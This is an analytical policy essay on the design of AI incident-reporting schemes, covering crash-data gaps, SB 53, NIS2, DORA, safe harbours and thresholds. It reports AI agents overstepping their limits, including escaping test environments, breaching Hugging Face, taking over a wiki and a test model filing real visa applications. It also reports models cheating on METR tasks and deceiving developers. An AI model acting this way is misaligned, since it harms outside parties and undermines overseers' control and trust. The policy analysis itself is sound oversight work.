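A company has to report only the crashes it has notice of, which can leave a serious gap for Level 2 systems. Consumer Reports (2026) cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one after two weeks, from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its vehicles, but had not designed its data collection system to send crash information.

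Consumer Reports wants manufacturers that can monitor their vehicles to be required to find crashes. NHTSA responds that "notice" already includes information from any source, including media reports. The definition is that broad, but a company can comply fully and still never learn of a crash.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. If two manufacturers each had 100 reportable crashes, but one learned of 95 and the other of 40, the first would look more than twice as dangerous. The gap between companies is probably much smaller for automated driving systems, whose operators monitor their fleets closely and face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

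### Miles from another source

The crash order does not require companies to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and the agency does not adjust its counts for either. The counts therefore depend on how widely and where companies deploy a system, as well as on how it behaves, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes. Santoro is too generous to the order in calling automated vehicles the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely does not exist.

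Researchers can calculate a rate only if the company publishes its mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) combines 648 reported crashes involving Waymo's vehicles in four cities, from June 2025 to April 2026, with about 116 million miles estimated from the company's announcements. This gives 5.6 reported crashes per million miles.

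The estimate is much weaker for individual cities. It gives 2.9 crashes per million miles for Phoenix and 10.2 for Austin, but each city's miles are estimated from its share of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025. A city where the service had grown quickly would get too few miles and too high a rate. The crash count is as good as the order's rules allow, and almost all the uncertainty comes from the mileage estimates.

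NHTSA regards its order as an early warning of defects and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. That is reasonable for a regulator looking for faulty parts, but less helpful to a city deciding whether to allow more driverless cars. IIHS has asked for monthly mileage by location.

The lessons about thresholds, definitions of severity and missing notice apply to AI incident schemes of any kind, but data as good as the crash data is harder to get for other AI incidents. A collision leaves damage and often witnesses, and researchers can compare it with a national sample of police-recorded crashes. No such sample exists for harmful chatbot conversations or unfair rejections by hiring software. NHTSA's form also includes a field for the version of the driving software, which can help investigators link crashes with a common cause, although companies may ask to keep it from the public.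 California's list of what a frontier developer must report does not include the model's version.

### Stating a severity figure with its exclusions

1. Write down the question that the figure answers. Mengesha and colleagues recommend the form "Among [these subjects] that [have this exposure], how many [events] per [period]?" This exposes vague terms early, such as whether an "event" is a person, a conversation or a news story.
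2. Give the number of recorded events at each level of severity, and the worst one. An average alone could come from many different mixtures.
3. List what the rules exclude and the date of any change. Check for exemptions and summary reports as well as the main definition.
4. Say which way each exclusion pushes the average. Leaving out events milder than the true average raises it, and leaving out more severe ones lowers it. Every exclusion lowers the total.
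5. Recalculate the figure under other reasonable definitions of severity, and report the range.
6. Estimate missing events separately for those the rules admit and those they exclude. Overlap between databases can help only with events that at least one of them admits. For the rest, look for surveys, market data or a vendor's records, and write "unknown" if the plausible range is wider than a factor of 100.
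7. Work out how much excluded harm would overturn the conclusion. The broad scheme in the invented year recorded 2,000 units of harm, so three missing events of 1,000 units would be enough to make "we record most of the harm" false. Readers can then judge whether three such events are plausible.
8. Give the exposure and its source, or state that nobody has measured it.

Applied to the US crash data, the result might read:

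*From 2021 to August 2026, companies reported 2,450 distinct crashes on US public roads in which an automated driving system was engaged. Between 13% and 43% involved an injury, an air bag or a tow, depending on which tows count. Since June 2025 the order has excluded some crashes with damage of $1,000 or less, which raises the serious share in later months. It does not cover harm without a collision, and nobody has estimated how much of that there is. Companies do not have to report mileage, so these figures cannot show how often a serious crash happens.*

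## Widening a scheme's scope

Stating a figure's exclusions helps its readers, but the excluded events stay unrecorded until someone changes the rules. The change needed depends on which test an event fails. For events that California's SB 53 leaves out, assuming a frontier model was involved in each, these are roughly the smallest changes that would work:

| Event | Smallest change that would make it reportable |
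|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Drop the injury condition |
| An agent in a test breaks into another company's database | Add a category for breaches without injury, and state that it covers tests |
| A dosing error kills 60 patients, or a faulty update costs 4,000 firms $300,000 each | Drop the list of conduct, and treat harm with one cause as one incident |
| A billing model overcharges two million households by $3 each | The same two changes, with a money threshold below $6 million |
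| One vendor's software rejects the same applicants at every employer | Cover violations of rights, bind the vendor, and count patterns across its customers |

### Near misses and hazards

Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not cover near misses, and SB 53 covers events without harm only if a model deceives its developer. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses to detect problems, and that AI has no widely used equivalent.

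A scheme that copies the OECD's definition of a hazard will cover much more than near misses. The definition includes any "circumstance" that could plausibly lead to an incident, and a circumstance can last for years. If users can talk a model into giving dangerous advice, that weakness is a hazard for as long as the model is on sale, and a developer would not know when or how often to report it. Wei and Heim's definitions suit a legal duty better. They define a hazard as a condition of the system and a near miss as an event that could have caused harm. A reporting deadline can run from the date of a near miss, and known weaknesses can go into a periodic summary.

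NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, has wording that an AI law could borrow to cover near misses. It defines these as events that could have compromised data or services but were prevented or did not materialise, and it lets companies report them voluntarily. Companies must also report some events that have not yet done harm, because a "significant incident" is one that has caused or "is capable of causing" severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Adding "is capable of causing" to SB 53 would make stolen weights reportable before anyone used them. The weakness is that the company decides what an event could have caused, and it has a reason to underestimate the potential harm.

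GovAI recommends going further than NIS2 by making near-miss reports mandatory and having independent investigators examine serious incidents and sufficiently serious near misses.

The usual objection to a wider scope is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. Whether they would depends on the wording of the reporting duty. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and a state agency could read dozens of reports. But Arnold and Llerena describe the evaluation group METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and a duty to report every attempt would produce far more reports than anyone could use. A workable rule would require a report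 only when the behaviour affected, or nearly affected, somebody outside the company.

Mandatory reporting also fails if companies stop looking for near misses. A developer that never searches its test logs has no near misses to report and appears safer than one that searches them, so a reporting duty also needs a minimum standard of monitoring.

### Training, testing and internal use

OpenAI has proposed one way to widen a scheme's scope. On 21 August 2026, a month after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, the company asked that California's SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Developers would have to monitor frontier models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI also wanted stronger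 cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from bypassing internal controls.

Constantin calls OpenAI the first major lab to ask for changes to the law and says the company once opposed it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes the history more carefully, reporting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to the governor asked for state rules to match federal and international ones but did not name SB 53.

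OpenAI's proposal would define a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" widens the scope to include near misses, but conduct must meet both conditions, and several events of 2026 would probably fail at least one. The agents that took over a German wiki were posting on a site that anyone may edit, so they probably bypassed no security controls. Hoefer describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the episode to the government, but OpenAI's definition would not have required it to.

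The published accounts also describe a duty to monitor, which differs from a duty to report. A legislator who wanted reports would have to add a reporting duty explicitly.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events based on what a government could learn from them. An event would qualify if it was unexpected, indicated advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. They also want transparency laws to shift their focus from released models to non-public ones, because developers are likely to run their most capable systems internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

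Their test would include the visa applications, since nobody expected a model to file them. The drawback is that "unexpected" depends on what the staff expected. A team that has seen a hundred escapes may find the next one unremarkable, just when a regulator would most want to hear about it. One alternative is to use a fact that an outsider could check, for example:

*A frontier model, at any time after its training begins, acts on a system, account or person outside the developer's control in a way the developer did not authorise.*

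This would cover the Hugging Face breach, the wiki and the visa forms. It would also settle whether SB 53's phrase "was trained" excludes a model still in training. It would bring in some trivial events, such as an agent leaving a harmless comment on a public forum, so it is tolerable only if the report is short. It would miss dangerous behaviour that stayed inside the developer's network, including the warning signs at OpenAI in May.

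### What became of the California amendment

OpenAI's request came too late for 2026, ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

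The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting and shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and let the state order a dangerous model to be shut down.

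None of this is law yet. Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once in office. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, wants Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

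A shorter deadline would not add any events to California's records unless the definition changed too. Under the present definition it could make things worse, because a developer would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to write up an event that is reportable only if a model practised deception. Two days would be reasonable if the trigger were simpler.

Hoefer reports that the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies published guidance the next day that covers incidents during training, but following it is voluntary.

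### Adding up small events

EU law already has rules that treat several minor incidents as one reportable incident. Two of these rules, from cybersecurity and finance, are nearly identical in form.

The first is in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which gives NIS2 exact thresholds for cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and some other digital companies. Incidents that are too small individually count together as one significant incident if they meet three conditions:

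- They have occurred at least twice within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they have caused, or could cause, the company a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower.

The second belongs to DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 has the same first two conditions. Its third is that the incidents together meet the ordinary test for a "major" incident. To meet that test, they must have affected critical services and either involved a malicious break-in that could lead to data loss or crossed at least two other thresholds. Those thresholds include the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption and costs above €100,000. DORA can therefore count combined harm other than financial loss. All but the smallest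 financial firms must check for recurring incidents every month.

Suppose three cloud companies, each with a turnover above €10 million, use the same model to maintain customer records. The model has a fault that corrupts some of the records. If no other criterion applies, the NIS2 rule gives these results:

| Company | Losses from the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | €200,000 in January and €350,000 in April | One significant incident of €550,000 |
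| B | €300,000 in February | Not reportable |
| C | €400,000 in March | Not reportable |

The fault cost €1.25 million, but the authorities would learn of €550,000 of it and have no reason to think another company was involved. The rule adds up incidents over time at one company but not across companies, which is necessary when companies share a model.

A designer could fix this by counting events at any deployer of the same model and adding up the losses of everyone affected. The second change is needed because NIS2 counts only the reporting company's financial loss. If a billing model overcharged two million households, the company that sent the bills would have lost nothing and could have made a profit. With both changes, the corrupted accounts of the 4,000 firms would count as one loss of $1.2 billion, and it would no longer matter when each firm received the update, as long as all the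 losses fell within six months.

The developer would have to add up the losses, though, because only it is likely to know which deployers use which version. The rule would therefore also have to require deployers to tell the developer about losses that are individually too small to report, which is its main drawback. It would fail whenever the common cause was hard to identify, as it was even for OpenAI when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The word "apparent" helps, because a company would have to start counting before an investigation was finished. A six-month window would still miss a fault that did a little damage once a year.

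### Trend reports for medical devices

Article 88 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. The increase must be one that could significantly affect the device's balance of benefits and risks, and the incidents must have led, or be capable of leading, to risks that are unacceptable when weighed against the intended benefits. The manufacturer measures the increase against the frequency or severity it had foreseen for a given period in its technical documentation and product information, rather than against a fixed total. It must state its statistical method and the observation period in its plan for monitoring the device on the market.

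Combining counts across deployers can reveal a model fault that is spread thinly over many of them. Suppose ten hospitals use a triage model, and its maker expects two minor misrankings per hospital each quarter. In one quarter, every hospital has three. If the true rate had not changed, a single hospital would still see three or more about 32% of the time, so none of the ten has reason for concern from its own count. Together, though, they had 30 misrankings instead of the expected 20, and chance would produce 30 or more only about 2% of the time. The combined increase is therefore statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The maker would still have to decide whether the increase changed the balance of benefit and risk.

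Article 88 applies only to increases, so a device that has always caused a lot of minor harm never triggers it. If a manufacturer predicted 30 misrankings and 30 occurred, it would have nothing to report. AI developers may also update a model several times within one observation period, and each update can make the old baseline meaningless. A scheme that adopts this rule should have someone other than the developer approve the baseline, and should pair the rule with a ceiling on total harm.

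### When one supplier's failure hits many firms

DORA also allows combined reports on incidents with a shared cause. Under Implementing Regulation 2025/302, a supplier that handles reporting for several financial firms can file one report about an incident that affected them all. The incident must come from an outside technology supplier that serves more than one of the firms, and each firm must have classified it as major. The firms must all be in one member state and under the same authority, which must have given explicit permission. The largest banks, trading venues and central counterparties still have to report individually.

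A combined report saves work and immediately shows the authority that the failures have a common source. It does not widen the scheme's scope, because every firm it covers already had a major incident. If one model caused a minor problem at each of 500 banks, there would be no reports to combine. The procedure also applies only within one country, so a fault that affected firms in 12 countries would produce at least 12 reports.

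The OECD takes a lighter approach. Its common framework for AI incident reports, published in 2025, lists 29 criteria for describing an incident. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the OECD intends the framework as a global benchmark. One of the criteria records whether several AI systems were involved. Adding such a field to a form takes almost no work, and an analyst could use it to find every report of systems that reacted to each other.

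But a field on the report form can only be used for events that the scheme already covers, and the person filling it in often sees only one of the systems involved. When several systems share a fault, the model's name and version would be more useful, because a regulator could match the reports even if nobody had noticed the connection.

### Reports from people other than the developer

A scheme that binds only frontier developers misses harm from everyone else's systems. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting on open models and AI agents, partly because half of the agents people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed to run in unconstrained environments. Most of those agents could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer, and no frontier developer monitors what they do.

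Wei and Heim describe two ways for a scheme to take reports from many kinds of people. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes, with separate ones for pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers, technicians and others. MedWatch, which collects reports of problems with medicines in the US, is a single system with different forms for different reporters. A single system seems better for AI, because a victim often can't tell whether the developer, the deployer or a tool the agent used was at fault, and so wouldn't know which programme to choose.

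Outsiders often lack the evidence needed for a report. Hugging Face had a detailed log of its intruder's actions and still could not identify the model involved. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to its source, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Both would help outsiders report incidents more than another web form would.

Employees have better evidence, but they risk more by reporting it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees its whistleblower rules protect. The November recommendations would extend the protections to contractors and former employees. Auditors could report too, but being paid by the developer can make this difficult. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay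 on good terms with the labs. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

### Periodic summaries

Summaries let a scheme cover common events without requiring a separate report for each. SB 53 already uses summaries for large developers' assessments of risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Arnold and Llerena want more periodic reporting on non-public models. They cite METR's argument that periodic reporting saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. They would also let companies anonymise and aggregate some reports.

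The FDA's hidden database of 5.7 million device incidents shows the danger of letting manufacturers report in summary form. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation has tighter rules. Under Article 87(9), a manufacturer can summarise similar serious incidents with the same device or type of device if it has found the root cause or taken corrective action in the field, or if the incidents are common and well documented. The authorities must first agree to the format, content and frequency of the summaries. A scheme for AI could also require an individual report for every death and publish the totals. The FDA's programme required individual reports for deaths but did not publish the totals, and this misled surgeons.

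### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences of reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes one because developers are reluctant to disclose anything that could increase their liability. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a bond in advance and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

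The reluctance is rational. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. In November, California's attorney general sued the company over cyberattacks by its agents. The suit may be well founded, but other developers' lawyers will have noticed that it followed the disclosure.

Wei and Heim explain that a scheme designed for learning and one designed for accountability need opposite features, so few schemes manage both. They suggest running separate schemes. A broad safe harbour could let a reckless developer gain immunity by filing a report. A narrower one would stop a plaintiff from using the report itself as evidence but leave the logs, the witnesses and the victim's claim untouched. This would protect candid reporting without shielding developers from liability for their conduct, although a plaintiff could still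 learn from a report where to look for evidence.

### Rulemaking powers

No legislature will predict every kind of incident, so Arnold and Llerena want to give agencies a narrow power to refine what companies must report. They expect the list to shrink as well as grow, since some events will be less worth reporting once people understand them.

California's Office of Emergency Services has very little power to widen SB 53's scope. It can designate federal reporting rules at least as strict as SB 53's for companies to follow instead, but it can't add a category of incident. New York's new office can consider additional reporting requirements. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and co-authors, presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which regulating early may entrench bad policy and regulating late leaves society exposed. Letting a regulator adjust the definition of a reportable incident would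 fit that reasoning better than waiting for a new bill each time an unforeseen kind of incident occurs.

An agency can use the same power to narrow a scheme. The US road safety regulator raised its crash-reporting thresholds in 2025 by amending its own order, without a vote in Congress. To guard against this, a legislature could let the agency add categories freely but require it, before removing a category, to publish an estimate of the reports that would be lost.

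### Two stages or one high threshold

Most of these repairs widen a scheme, and the burden objection applies to all of them. The best answer is to ask for very little at first. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies file a simple notice of the incident, then a thorough report once they have dealt with the problem or if officials ask for one. They would apply the narrow categories in today's laws only to the more demanding disclosures.

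NIS2 already requires reports in stages. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The same threshold applies at every stage, so the stages spread out the work without covering more events. Arnold and Llerena's version sets a low threshold for the notice and a high one for the detailed report.

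The time required is easy to estimate if we assume ten harmful AI events a year and 300 near misses for each, which is the upper estimate. We also assume that a first notice takes a company one hour to write and an official half an hour to read, while a detailed report takes the company 100 hours.

| | Single high threshold | Wide first notice, narrow second report |
|---|---|---|
| First notices | None | 3,010 |
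| Detailed reports | 10 | 50 |
| Company hours | 1,000 | 8,010 |
| Official hours spent reading notices | None | 1,505 |

The two-stage scheme takes companies eight times as many hours, but that is less than half of the 19,208 hours a year that US companies are expected to spend on automated vehicle crash reports. Reading the notices would take one official roughly a working year. For an industry of this size, that seems a modest amount of work for detailed reports on 40 more events and a record of the rest.

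The first threshold can be low, but it has to be clear, because the estimate is sensitive to the number of notices. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. If the definition had been loose enough to include 5% of them, that review alone would have produced about 7,050 notices.

A single high threshold is easier to enforce, since 51 deaths are difficult to dispute, and it spares the regulator thousands of warnings it has no staff to read. A state that will not pay for staff to read them should probably keep the narrow duty and leave near misses to a voluntary exchange. But a high threshold with a short form, which is what California has now, is hard to defend, because the state learns only a little about disasters that will be in the news anyway.

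### Whether widening changes what gets recorded

No AI incident scheme has published incident counts from before and after adding a category, so there is no direct evidence that any of these fixes would work for AI. New York's original warning signs would have provided a test, but lawmakers removed them before they took effect.

Two studies from other industries support taking reports from more people. In the study that put reporting of aircraft collisions with wildlife at 91%, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. Wei and Heim also describe an emergency room study in which healthcare workers identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers identified some too. Neither study shows that the extra incidents were more severe than the ones already on file.

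The closest thing to a comparison for AI comes from incidents in the summer of 2026. The EU's Code of Practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches that does not require an injury. California's law has no such category. The European Commission received notices about the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's break-ins, while California said that the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold. We would expect this difference if the extra category mattered. But OpenAI also sent the Commission a report about the German wiki, which fits no category well, so the companies may have been reporting out of caution and might have done so even under narrower rules.

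California could run a better test. Its first annual report on incidents is due from January 2027, before any new law is likely to take effect, and will provide a baseline even if the total is zero. Sidhu and colleagues warn that constantly revising categories makes records from different years impossible to compare. If the state marks each later incident report with the rule that required it, anyone can count the old and new categories separately.
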